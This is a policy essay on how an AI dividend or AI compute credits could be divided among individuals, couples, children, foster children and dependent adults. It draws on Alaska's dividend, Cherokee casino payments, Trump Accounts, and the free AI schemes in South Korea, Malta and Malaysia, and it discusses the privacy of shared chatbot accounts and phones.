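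These figures probably overstate what a dividend would do. The payments shrank as the family earned more, which reduced the gain from each hour of work. A flat dividend would not do this. Women's working lives have also become more like men's since the 1970s. In the recent American trial that paid $1,000 a month, recipients cut their hours only slightly.

In Manitoba, 57 percent of wives in the comparison group were satisfied with their husbands' help around the house, and the payments raised that by about 15 percentage points. The increase could mean that the money made homes fairer, but a wife who works less outside the home may also be more satisfied because she has time to do the housework herself.

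None of these experiments compared individual payments with household ones, so they can't show which would lead more women to give up work. But the design of the payments suggests that Orloff's concern applies more to a household payment with an income test than to a flat individual one. Money in a wife's own account could let her choose to work less, but she would still gain as much from each hour of work. A joint income test shrinks the household's payment as she earns more, so she gains less from working and has a reason to stop even if she would rather continue.

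### An owner's share or relief of need

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the money is for. If it is an owner's share of what AI earns, everyone should get the same amount, as shareholders do. If it exists to keep people out of poverty, the amount should depend on what they need, which depends on whether they share a home.

In *Basic Income in a Globalized Economy*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght apply the first idea to the atmosphere. It can safely absorb only so much carbon, and they argue that every human being has an equal claim to that capacity. They would cap emissions, auction the right to emit, and divide the revenue equally among everyone in the world. They reject charging countries for the damage they have done or the benefit they get from a stable climate, because they see the question as how to share a scarce resource that belongs to all.

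The argument carries over to AI if the books, code and conversations that AI systems learned from are a common inheritance. It is weaker if they are the work of particular people, because then a novelist or a prolific programmer could ask for more than someone who never wrote anything online. The argument would also apply to people in other countries, since people in India and Nigeria wrote some of the training data too. An equal share for everyone in the world would be much smaller than the $1,030 that Sanders's fund might pay each American.

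Common ownership doesn't always lead to equal payments either. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a global dividend on natural resources, based on the idea that countries aren't entitled to keep the whole value of the oil or metals under their land. But he wants the money to help the world's poor meet their basic needs.

If the government pays couples a lower rate because they save by sharing a home, it is hard to justify ignoring other differences in need. Rent is far higher in San Francisco than in rural Ohio, and a disabled person may have costs that a healthy one doesn't. The largest difference is in other income, so a dividend based on need would logically have an income test. If the payment assumes that partners share, the test would have to include a partner's earnings, which brings back the high tax on second earners. An existing benefits system already deals with all of this,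 though imperfectly, which is a reason to leave adjustments for need to that system and keep the dividend simple.

Bores's proposal to pay people when AI displaces workers doesn't fit either idea well if it works as insurance. Someone who loses a $24,000 job has lost $24,000 whether they live alone or with a partner, so the payment should vary with the lost wage but not with who else lives in the home.

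Whether to pay couples less also depends on the size of the dividend. At $1,310 per adult, roughly what Sanders's fund could pay if only adults received it, a couple would gain $786 a year by living apart under the OECD-modified rule, hardly enough to justify investigating anyone's home. At the $1 million a year in *AI 2040*, the gain would be $600,000, but nobody would be poor with or without it, so need would no longer be a reason to pay couples less. Household-based amounts make the most sense at around $12,000, where the dividend is most of what some people live on but isn't quite enough for one person living alone.

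## Shares for children and dependent adults

About 73 million of the 340 million people in the United States are under 18. If the government paid everyone an equal dividend, children would be due more than a fifth of the money, and most of them can't open a bank account without an adult. Some adults, such as people with advanced dementia, can't manage money either. An equal dividend sets how much these people are due, but someone else has to receive the money for them.

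The government has to decide whether children get a dividend at all and, if they do, whether to pay it to a parent, lock it in an account until the child grows up, or do some of each. In November 2025 President Trump promised "a dividend of at least $2000 a person" from tariff revenue, except for people on high incomes. Wiseman (2025), in *Tax wonks see Trump blowing his tariff revenue bonanza on half-baked plan*, reported that it was unclear whether children would get one, so a couple with two children might have expected either $8,000 or $4,000. The question was never settled. Congress had not passed the necessary law when the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February 2026, and importers then began to collect refunds of the money meant to fund the dividend.

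### Spending the money now or saving it

Suppose everyone's share is $12,000 a year, the parents have no other income, and the children are all under 14. On the OECD-modified scale, each member of the family lives as well as a single person with the income shown here:

| Home | Parents spend the children's shares | Parents get 40%, the rest is locked | All of the children's shares are locked |
|---|---|---|---|
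| Two adults, no children | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Two adults, two children | $22,857 | $16,000 | $11,429 |
| Two adults, four children | $26,667 | $16,000 | $8,889 |
| One adult, two children | $22,500 | $13,500 | $7,500 |

If parents can spend their children's full shares, larger families live better than smaller ones, because a young child brings in as much as an adult but costs less. If the shares are locked until adulthood, each extra child lowers the family's standard of living. Paying parents $4,800 a year per child, 40 percent of an adult's share, keeps a couple's standard of living the same however many young children they have. Saving the other $7,200 a year at 4 percent interest would give each child about $185,000 at 18.

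Sanders's fund might pay $1,030 per person. If children's shares were locked until they turned 18, a couple with two children would have $2,060 to spend, compared with $2,620 under an adults-only dividend with the same total cost. In return, each child would have about $26,400 at 18.

Richer parents can also offset a lock on their children's shares more easily, because those who already save $1,030 a year for college can stop and spend that money instead. The lock therefore mainly restricts families with no savings, who most need the money now.

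### Alaska lets parents spend it

In Alaska, an adult sponsor applies for a child's dividend and receives it. Each application can have only one sponsor, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Applying for a Child*. The state doesn't check how a parent spends the money. A family of five received $16,420 in 2022 and $5,000 in 2025.

Researchers have mostly studied what happens to children in years when the dividend is larger. Lindsey Bullinger, Analisa Packham and Kerri Raissian estimated in 2023 that an extra $1,000 in the first months of a child's life made a report to child protection services by age three about 10 percent less likely. Other studies found slightly heavier babies and less obesity among young children. These comparisons are fairly credible because the size of the dividend has depended largely on financial markets and politics, not on how Alaskan children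 are doing. But they measure the effect of a larger payment to the whole family, so they can't show what the child's own share did or whether a trust would have done better.

Paying parents for each child could also encourage people to have more children. Nishant Yonzan, Laxman Timilsina and Inas Kelly estimated in 2020 that the dividend raised Alaska's fertility by about 13 percent between 1982 and 1988. That seems a lot for a payment that was below $1,000 in most of those years, and part of the rise may have come from the oil boom and crash Alaska went through in that decade. But at $12,000 a year, a child would bring the parents $216,000 by age 18, which would very likely affect how many children people had.

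### The Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, has divided half of its casino profits equally among its members since the late 1990s. Adults receive their shares in cash twice a year, and at first got about $4,000 a year. The tribe invests the children's shares until they turn 18, or 21 if they haven't finished high school. *Wired* reported in 2017 that one young man had received $105,000 after taxes. The tribe has since begun to pay out the children's shares in stages up to age 25.

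A long-running study of children's mental health was under way nearby. It had enrolled 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in 1993, about 350 of them American Indian, so researchers could compare Cherokee children with neighbours whose families received nothing. Jane Costello and her colleagues reported in 2003 that among Cherokee children whose families had left poverty, behavioural problems fell by 40 percent, to about the level of children who had never been poor. Anxiety and depression didn't change. The researchers attributed the improvement mainly to parents supervising their children more closely.

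Randall Akee and his co-authors (2010) compared Cherokee children who were young when the payments began with those who were nearly grown, using non-Indian children as a comparison group to account for other changes over time. In families that had been poor, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made minor crime at 16 and 17 22 percent less common. Parents did not work less.

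The children's behaviour improved while their parents were spending the adult shares and the children's own shares were held in trust. The Cherokee results are often cited in favour of giving money to children, but they support giving families money to spend during childhood and provide little evidence about trusts. The trust may have contributed to the extra schooling, since younger children stood to receive more from it and so had more reason to get a diploma.

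Large sums also carry some danger. Tim Bruckner and two co-authors found in 2011 that accidental deaths among the Cherokee rose in the months of the large casino payments. A much larger payment at 18 could do more harm, which is a good reason to pay it in stages.

An AI dividend could copy the federal rule for tribes that divide casino profits among their members. These tribes must protect children's shares, but they can release money to a parent when the child needs it for health, education or welfare. This helps families in trouble, but someone has to review each request, which would be expensive for 73 million children.

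### Trump Accounts

Trump Accounts, which opened for contributions in July 2026, are investment accounts for nearly every American child. The government adds $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds that track American share indexes, and the child can't withdraw it until the year they turn 18. From then on the account works like an ordinary retirement account. Withdrawals are generally taxable, with a further 10 percent tax before age 59½ unless the money goes to an approved purpose such as college or a first home.

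Few parents signed up at first. The Treasury had processed about 5.6 million electronic forms before 30 July, for about 73 million eligible children (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). An Alaskan parent who fills in a form gets money to spend within the year, but a parent who signed up a twelve-year-old, who was too old for the government's $1,000, typically got an account that stayed empty until someone paid into it. The Treasury had argued in its proposed rules (Federal Register, 2026) that tax privacy law prevented it from opening accounts automatically. It changed its mind in September and opened more than 60 million accounts, pooled in one large trust. Parents still have to claim an account to manage it, and must file separately for the $1,000.

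Britain's Child Trust Funds suggest that many of these accounts will go unclaimed. Children born between 2002 and 2011 received accounts, which tax officials opened if the parents didn't. In 2024, more than 600,000 young adults had still not claimed theirs, which held about £2,200 on average. A program that held children's AI dividends for 18 years would need a way to find the owners when the money became available.

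The final sum also depends on when a child is born. Using past share returns, the Treasury calculated that $1,000 invested at birth for children born between 1926 and 2006 would typically have grown to $6,180 by age 18. Children born in the worst tenth of those years would have had less than $2,980, and those born in the best tenth would have had more than $13,800.

### A SpaceX share for each child

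In October 2026 Elon Musk promised to give every American child a share in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. In November SpaceX (2026) said it would give one new share to "every currently active Trump Account" and that Musk would match it. In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) valued the two shares at about $255 per child, or $1,020 for a family with four children. On 6 December Musk said he hoped the company's shares would start to arrive within about a week. His matching shares will come later because he is not allowed to transfer them until June 2027.

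Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*, notes that SpaceX hasn't said whether an account that no parent has claimed counts as active. If it doesn't, children whose parents miss the announcement will lose out, probably including some in chaotic or very poor homes.

Families can't refuse the shares, and generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. According to the Treasury's rules, donors hope recipients will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation." The shares have financial value but are risky. SpaceX's share price fell 13 percent between mid-October, just before Musk's promise, and 25 November. The shares also give recipients very little control. SpaceX's gift to 70 million children would carry about 0.1 percent of the votes, while Musk controls about 82 percent.

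Under the rules on donated shares, donors can also choose groups of at least 5,000 children by birth year and area. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, is giving shares first to children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. Choosing by area avoids testing parents' income, but it leaves out poor children in rich areas.

Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes similar accounts for adults, each with $1,000 or $5,000 in technology shares and a chance to cash out the gains every couple of years. To save money, she suggests limiting the accounts to households with less than $500,000 of wealth, which would make one person's eligibility depend on what a partner owns.

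### Parents who live apart

When separated parents both apply for the same child's dividend in Alaska, a custody order usually doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't mention the dividend. The parents must agree or get a court order that names one of them. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Competing Application Status*, the division denies both applications if the dispute isn't resolved by the end of the year. It can still pay the money if the dispute is resolved later, and if it never is, the child can claim the money within two years of turning 18. These rules give the parents a reason to settle and protect the child's claim if they don't, but a parent who needs the money for rent could wait years for a court to decide.

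The government could instead pay each separated parent half of the child's dividend. This would be simple, though unfair to a parent who has the child nearly all the time. Paying by the night would be fairer in theory, but with a dividend of $12,000 a year, each night would be worth about $33, and parents would have a new reason to argue over weekends.

A locked account removes most of this conflict, since neither parent can spend the money. Under the Treasury's proposed rules for Trump Accounts, a legal guardian has first priority to open an account, followed by a parent, an adult sibling and then a grandparent. If both parents apply, officials accept the first form they process, and the parent who filed it normally manages the account. An estranged parent could therefore end up managing the account, but could do little harm beyond choosing a different index fund or moving the account to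 another provider.

### Children in state care

Alaska's child welfare agency applies for the children in its custody and holds their dividends in trust. According to FindLaw's *Permanent fund dividend*, the young person gets the money at 21, or from 18 if they have left care, and a court can release it earlier if that is in the child's interest. In a case published by FindLaw, a mother asked for her twins' dividends eight days after giving up her parental rights. A lower court agreed, but the Alaska Supreme Court reversed the order because the state was entitled to hold the money for the children.

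The state may take foster children's shares of an AI dividend unless the law creating it explicitly forbids this. NPR and the Marshall Project reported in 2021 that American foster care agencies had taken at least $165 million of children's disability and survivor benefits in a single year to cover the cost of their care. The Supreme Court had allowed this practice in 2003.

Roughly 330,000 American children were in foster care in 2026. State agencies can open and manage Trump Accounts for children in their legal custody, and can deposit survivor benefits in them. When a child goes home or is adopted, the agency must hand the account to the new guardian, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Fostering the Future Powered by Trump Accounts*. But an agency can't claim the government's $1,000, according to the IRS's *Update to Form 4547 for State, Territorial and Tribal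 Child Welfare Agencies*. The money can be claimed only by someone who expects to claim the child as a tax dependant, such as a parent or foster parent. A baby who moves between several homes in a year may have nobody who qualifies.

Participation in the foster care accounts also varies with state politics. In December 2026 the White House said that every Republican governor had signed up, but only two of the 24 Democratic governors had (Robinson, 2026, *Trump admin slams Democrat governors over Trump Accounts for foster kids*). Automatic enrolment should reduce the damage, but an AI dividend for foster children should probably not depend on a governor's decision.

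### Teenagers in conflict with their parents

A sixteen-year-old who has left home after a fight is the hardest case for a rule that pays parents. The parents may still collect the money and spend none of it on the teenager. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Application on behalf of a child* requires the child to be in the sponsor's "lawful and physical custody", so in principle a parent can't claim for a child who lives elsewhere, but the state has to find out that the child has left. If nobody qualifies as a sponsor, the teenager may get nothing that year.

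A court can emancipate a minor, which gives them many of an adult's legal rights, but a teenager in a crisis may not be able to go through a court case. Alaska lets a minor apply for a dividend for their own baby, so a sixteen-year-old mother can be trusted with her child's money while her own dividend still goes to an adult.

The simplest improvement would be to let people collect their own dividend from 16, including those who get on with their parents. Some teenagers would waste the money, and their parents would lose income while still paying for food and rent. A government could limit both problems by paying the teenager only part of the share. For younger runaways, a social worker or a relative who houses them would need to be able to claim the share quickly, without first winning custody. Locking the money away would protect it from parents, but a teenager who had left home couldn't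 use it either.

### Adults who can't manage their money

Applying for another adult's dividend in Alaska requires legal authority, such as guardianship or a power of attorney. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Applying for Another Adult* says that spoken or written permission isn't enough, even from a husband or wife. Alaska's regulations, as published by Justia, also exclude people who take a payment or part of the dividend for acting as a sponsor. These rules make it harder for a controlling partner to apply in someone's name, but a daughter whose father has dementia and never signed a power of attorney may have to go to court for a $1,000 payment.

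Social Security, the federal pension and disability system, has a cheaper method. It appoints a representative payee, usually a relative, who receives the benefit and must spend it on the beneficiary's needs and save whatever is left. More than seven million people, many of them children, have a payee. Many payees must report each year on how they used the money, but spouses and parents who live with their child don't have to. The exemption saves a lot of paperwork but removes a check on the people who could most easily take the money.

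The government could pay an AI dividend through Social Security's representative payees, but it would have to extend their duties to cover the dividend. During the pandemic, many payees received the $1,200 payments for the people they looked after. Because the payments weren't Social Security benefits, payees didn't have to account for them, and some nursing homes wrongly kept residents' money.

Disabled people could also lose other support because of the dividend. Someone on Supplemental Security Income, the federal benefit for poor elderly and disabled people, generally loses it if they have more than $2,000 in savings. Medicaid pays for many nursing home residents but normally requires them to put most of their income toward their care, which can leave them as little as $30 a month. Unless Congress exempted the dividend, paying one of these residents $12,000 a year would mostly reduce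 what the government pays the home.

Money in a child's locked account can also be hard to withdraw when a disabled child turns 18. In England and Wales, some parents of young people with severe learning disabilities had to apply to a court before they could withdraw money from a Child Trust Fund. Trump Accounts partly avoid this problem by letting the adult in charge move the whole balance into an ABLE account in the year the child turns 17. An ABLE account is a savings account for disabled people, and up to $100,000 in it doesn't count against Supplemental Security Income. The family can make the transfer only in that year, so the agency should contact them well before the child's seventeenth birthday.

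## AI compute credits for individuals or households

Instead of money, a government could also share the gains from AI by giving people compute credits, which are rights to a set amount of AI computing. Companies usually measure that amount in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Sixth Tone's *A Chinese University's New Weekly Allowance* (2026) reports that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics already has a small scheme of this kind, which offers free tokens to everyone on campus, with a weekly allowance of 100 million.

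The best-known proposal for a whole population came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On a podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a model that did not exist yet. TechSpot quoted him saying that people could use, resell or donate their share. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quoted him saying that the holder would "own like part of the productivity".

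By July 2025, Sam Altman had expanded his proposal to include the "crazy idea" of dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, who could then use, sell or pool their allotments (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). He preferred this kind of "universal basic wealth" to a monthly cheque because he thought people wanted a stake in the future.

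By 2026 Altman saw compute as one option among several. In an interview on 30 April, he said that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had, though a fixed cash payment could still be useful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" instead. In June he told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies, but that he couldn't support a 50 percent stake, according to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026).

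The 2024 and 2025 versions give each person a share of AI compute. The term "collective ownership" leaves open whether each person would get one, since a public fund could own data centres without giving anyone a personal share.

OpenAI has also argued for a "Right to AI", which is closer to a public service than to a stake. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, the company compared AI to electricity and clean water. It wanted everyone to have useful free tools, though not unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. The comparison is awkward when choosing between individuals and households, because power companies meter a whole home without recording who used the power, whereas AI companies supply accounts that record every question.

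### When a credit works like cash

If people can sell credits freely, a credit is worth its market price to everyone. Suppose credits trade at 50 cents each and the government gives every adult 100. Someone who wants only 30 sells the other 70 for $35, and someone who wants 150 buys 50 more for $25. Both have in effect received $50. Deciding who should get the credits is then the same as deciding who should get cash, since a partner who controls the bank account gets the money from any sale, and a violent partner can demand a sale.

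AI companies don't currently offer anything like Altman's plan. OpenAI's terms for prepaid credits have barred people from transferring them, and unused credits expire after a year. Companies have reasons to keep such rules, because they can't easily tell who is using their models if strangers trade access. The plan would need the companies or a law to change the rules.

A credit that can't be sold may still work like cash for people who already pay for AI, because they can cancel their subscriptions and spend the money on something else. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) cites a government survey in which about a quarter of South Koreans paid for AI services, and a bank's survey that put the American figure at about 2 percent. The saving goes to whoever was paying, so if B pays $20 a month for A's subscription and the government then provides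 an equally good one free, B saves $240 a year and A gains nothing.

A non-transferable credit is worth less than its price to people who wouldn't have bought the service. Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. OpenAI's research grants have a similar limit. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) promised 14 projects a total of $1 million in money and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, but an institute can't pay its staff with the credits.

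But a credit that only one partner can use has an advantage over cash, which is that the couple can't divide it. Under the formula for the invented couple, A gets to consume 70 cents of every extra dollar that arrives in A's name and 30 cents of every dollar that arrives in B's. So if the government spends $240 a year on A's behalf, A gains:

- $72 from cash paid to B.
- $168 from cash paid to A.
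- Whatever a $240 subscription is worth to A, if it goes to A and only A can use it.

A would prefer the subscription to cash in A's own account only if the subscription is worth more than $168 to A, or 70 percent of its price. A would prefer it to cash sent to B if it is worth more than $72 to A. An AI service could therefore help A more than a household dividend that costs the same, even if A would never have bought the service. These thresholds depend on invented bargaining weights and assume that B doesn't respond by giving A less money.

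A partner who uses violence to get money also gains little from credits that can't be sold. That might make credits safer than cash, though the trial in Ecuador found that cash, vouchers and food reduced violence by about the same amount. But because the credits can't be sold, A can't use them to save for a deposit on a flat.

### Two partners and 200 credits

Non-transferable credits go to waste when partners want different amounts. Suppose the government gives A and B 100 credits each a month. A has lost a job and would need 150 to retrain and apply for work using AI, while B wants only 30.

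| Arrangement | A uses | B uses | Total used | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no transfers | 100 | 30 | 130 | 70 |
| Shared pool, each uses what they want | 150 | 30 | 180 | 20 |
| Shared pool, B limits A to 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| Separate, B gives A 50 | 150 | 30 | 180 | 20 |

A shared pool delivers 50 more credits than separate accounts if the partners get along. If B controls the pool and is stingy with it, the couple uses 80 fewer credits than with separate accounts, and A bears the whole loss. If every credit is equally useful, A does better on average with the pool as long as the chance of B behaving this way is below about 38 percent. If each extra credit is worth less than the last, so that four times as many credits are only twice as valuable to A, the threshold falls to about 29 percent.

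In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, published in September 2026, the British journalist O'Malley (2026) wrote that when his partner asked what he wanted for Christmas, he wondered whether she could buy him AI tokens. He calls running out of them one of the biggest problems in his life, with only a little exaggeration. If they each had 100 non-transferable credits, she couldn't give him hers.

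A shared pool of credits can also fail when the heavy user controls it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use credits all night, long after a person typing questions would have stopped. If B leaves several agents running, the pool may be empty when A needs five credits to understand a letter from a hospital.

The option in the last row of the table offers the benefits of the pool without this risk. Each partner owns their credits and can give some away, so A keeps 100 even if B is unwilling to share. B could still pressure A into a gift, but a government could limit the damage by letting people give credits only for the current month and cancel at any time. Google's family plans similarly combine individual and shared file storage. Each member has some space of their own and uses the shared space only after filling it.

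Separate credits matter most when partners are on opposing sides of a dispute. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants Congress to address unequal access to AI, partly because AI will help whoever has more of it win legal disputes. He gives the example of eviction, where landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't. A couple fighting an eviction could share credits, because they are on the same side. In a divorce, one partner could use up the shared credits that the other needed to prepare a case, or read what the other had prepared.

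### What a shared account reveals

People ask chatbots about things they might not tell a partner. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and his co-authors at OpenAI and Harvard classified a sample of ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share comes to more than 300 million a week. Many other messages concerned health.

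On a shared login, everyone's conversations appear in a list at the side of the screen. If A asks how to get a protection order, B can read the question, the answer and the date. Deleting the conversation may not be enough, because ChatGPT can also store facts about its user and use them in later conversations. B could ask for weekend ideas and get a reply that takes account of A's search for a one-bedroom flat. A could use ChatGPT's temporary mode, which leaves conversations out of the history, but would have to know about it and remember to use it every time.

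If the credits come from one pool, even separate histories don't hide everything. If the balance falls by 40 while B is asleep, B knows that A was using AI heavily at night. A family plan that shows the manager each member's usage reveals this more precisely. A government could avoid the problem by giving A a private allowance that only A can see, with only gifts between partners visible to both.

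The companies' products handle families in quite different ways:

- **OpenAI** forbids people to share a login. The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 link a parent's account to a teenager's but keep them separate. A parent can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as memory, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of serious danger.
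- **Google** lets a subscriber share a plan with up to five other people. Each uses their own Google account, so nobody sees anyone else's files or conversations. The plan's manager decides who belongs to the group and can see how much storage each person uses.
- **Microsoft** added its Copilot assistant to its family subscription in January 2025 but gave the AI features only to the subscription's owner. Up to six people could share the other software.

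A household benefit can end up going to one person. Under Microsoft's rule, the family pays for one plan and only one adult gets the AI. If a government bought such plans for every household, only the partner who happened to set up the account would have access, but the government would still count the whole family as covered in its official figures.

Workplace software would be a poor model for a household scheme. In ChatGPT's version for large organisations, administrators can obtain copies of staff conversations through a tool meant for legal compliance. Employers may have good reasons for this access, but in a household scheme built on the same software, one partner would be the administrator and could obtain copies of the other's conversations.

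An individual account doesn't keep A's conversations out of court. In the interview that Harvey summarises, Altman warned that OpenAI could have to hand over people's conversations in a lawsuit, because they aren't legally privileged as conversations with a therapist or lawyer are. He wanted the law to create such a privilege. Without one, B's lawyer could see A's questions in a divorce case.

### Governments that already provide AI

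South Korea has the most ambitious public scheme, "AI for All". Its services will open on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Groups of companies led by SK Telecom, KT and the messaging firm Kakao will run them on Korean models, and the government promises that they will match the quality of global companies' services. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), an analysis by the Korea Economic Institute of America, says that every resident will have free, unmetered use of a chatbot and of an agent that deals with public services. Koh's *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (2026), on the government's website, describes the service as open to "anyone in the country".

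Most of the arithmetic above doesn't matter if usage is unlimited. Neither partner has a balance the other could use up, or anything to sell. The partners who want 150 and 30 can use the full 180 without sharing an account.

The promise may be hard to keep if many people use the service heavily. According to TechSpot, the government is supplying up to 512 advanced Nvidia chips, or one for every 100,000 residents. The companies will have to provide the rest. If demand exceeds capacity, they will have to slow the service for everyone or limit use. Limits per person would raise the question of whether people could transfer their allowances, and limits per household would raise all the problems of the shared pool.

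Under an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in May, anyone in Malta who completes a free course on using AI gets a year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan. The two-hour course is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over, and people can choose a personal Microsoft Copilot subscription instead of ChatGPT Plus, according to Italpress' *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus to all adults after AI course*. Each person registers with their own eID, the electronic identity used for government services (Malta Digital Innovation Authority, *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*).

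Access in Malta is fully individual. A couple who both take the course get two subscriptions, and a fourteen-year-old can earn one too, whereas in Alaska a parent collects a fourteen-year-old's dividend. The scheme's weakness is that people have to sign up. More than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme*, 2026). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* later put the number who had finished at about 32,000, around 6 percent of the population. The government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, citing commercial sensitivity, so the public can't check its terms on users' data.

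Malaysia's offer is narrower, with free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). Eligibility is individual here too, so one partner can qualify while the other is excluded by age. Some Chinese cities give out computing vouchers, which are closer to Altman's credits, but mostly to businesses. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025.

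The national schemes in South Korea, Malta and Malaysia all provide AI to individuals, probably more because of how companies sell their products than because of any view about families. An AI subscription already comes with a personal login, so a government that wanted to supply households would have to ask for something different. Officials like paying cash dividends to households because one payment is cheaper to make than two, but a second AI login costs almost nothing until somebody uses it.

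### Whose phone it is

Individual AI credits are of little use to someone who can't access a device independently. Women in poorer countries are less likely than men to have a device. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated in 2025 that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet. If a government in one of these countries gave every adult 100 non-transferable credits, more of the women's credits than the men's would expire unused. If households pooled their credits, more would be used, but largely by men.

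Women who own phones often can't keep them private. Nithya Sambasivan and her co-authors interviewed 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh for a 2018 study and found that families commonly expected them to share their phones. The women protected their privacy by locking particular apps, deleting messages and searches, or not using the phone for some things. A woman who avoids searching for something because her brother-in-law borrows the phone will probably avoid asking a chatbot about it too.

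Sharing is also common in rich countries. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2020, 75 percent of American adults with a partner had given that partner their phone password, and 34 percent had looked through their partner's phone without the partner knowing. These studies asked about phones, so they are only indirect evidence about AI accounts, but the link is fairly strong because people tend to stay logged in to apps, and whoever unlocks the phone can open the chatbot.

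The evidence that a gap in device ownership leads to a gap in AI use is weaker in countries where nearly everyone has a phone. Chatterji and his co-authors estimated from first names that women made up 37 percent of ChatGPT's users in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025. In those countries, either partner in a couple could easily be the heavier AI user.

South Korea's design relies heavily on the phone. Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, explains that people will reach Kakao's service through its messaging app, KakaoTalk, without installing anything new. SK Telecom's group will offer agents by phone call and text for people who struggle with apps. This should help many older people who would never open a chatbot. But some of them rely on a spouse or child to handle their phone, and that person may then instruct the agent.

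SK Telecom's agent will also handle identity checks, payments and applications for public services on the user's behalf. If B picks up A's unlocked phone, B can read what A asked an ordinary chatbot. With an agent that can prove A's identity to the government, B might also be able to apply for A's benefits or change the bank account that receives them, depending on what checks the companies build in. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint before each payment or change of account would prevent some of this, but it wouldn't stop a partner who knows the PIN.

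A government that pays a cash dividend through such a system would especially have to watch for this, since a careful rule about whose account gets the money does little good if the agent on A's phone can change the account. It could require people to confirm a change of account in person or wait a few days for it, and send a warning to an address A has chosen. It could also let people use their own credits on computers in libraries and benefits offices, so that someone whose phone isn't private could still ask for advice.
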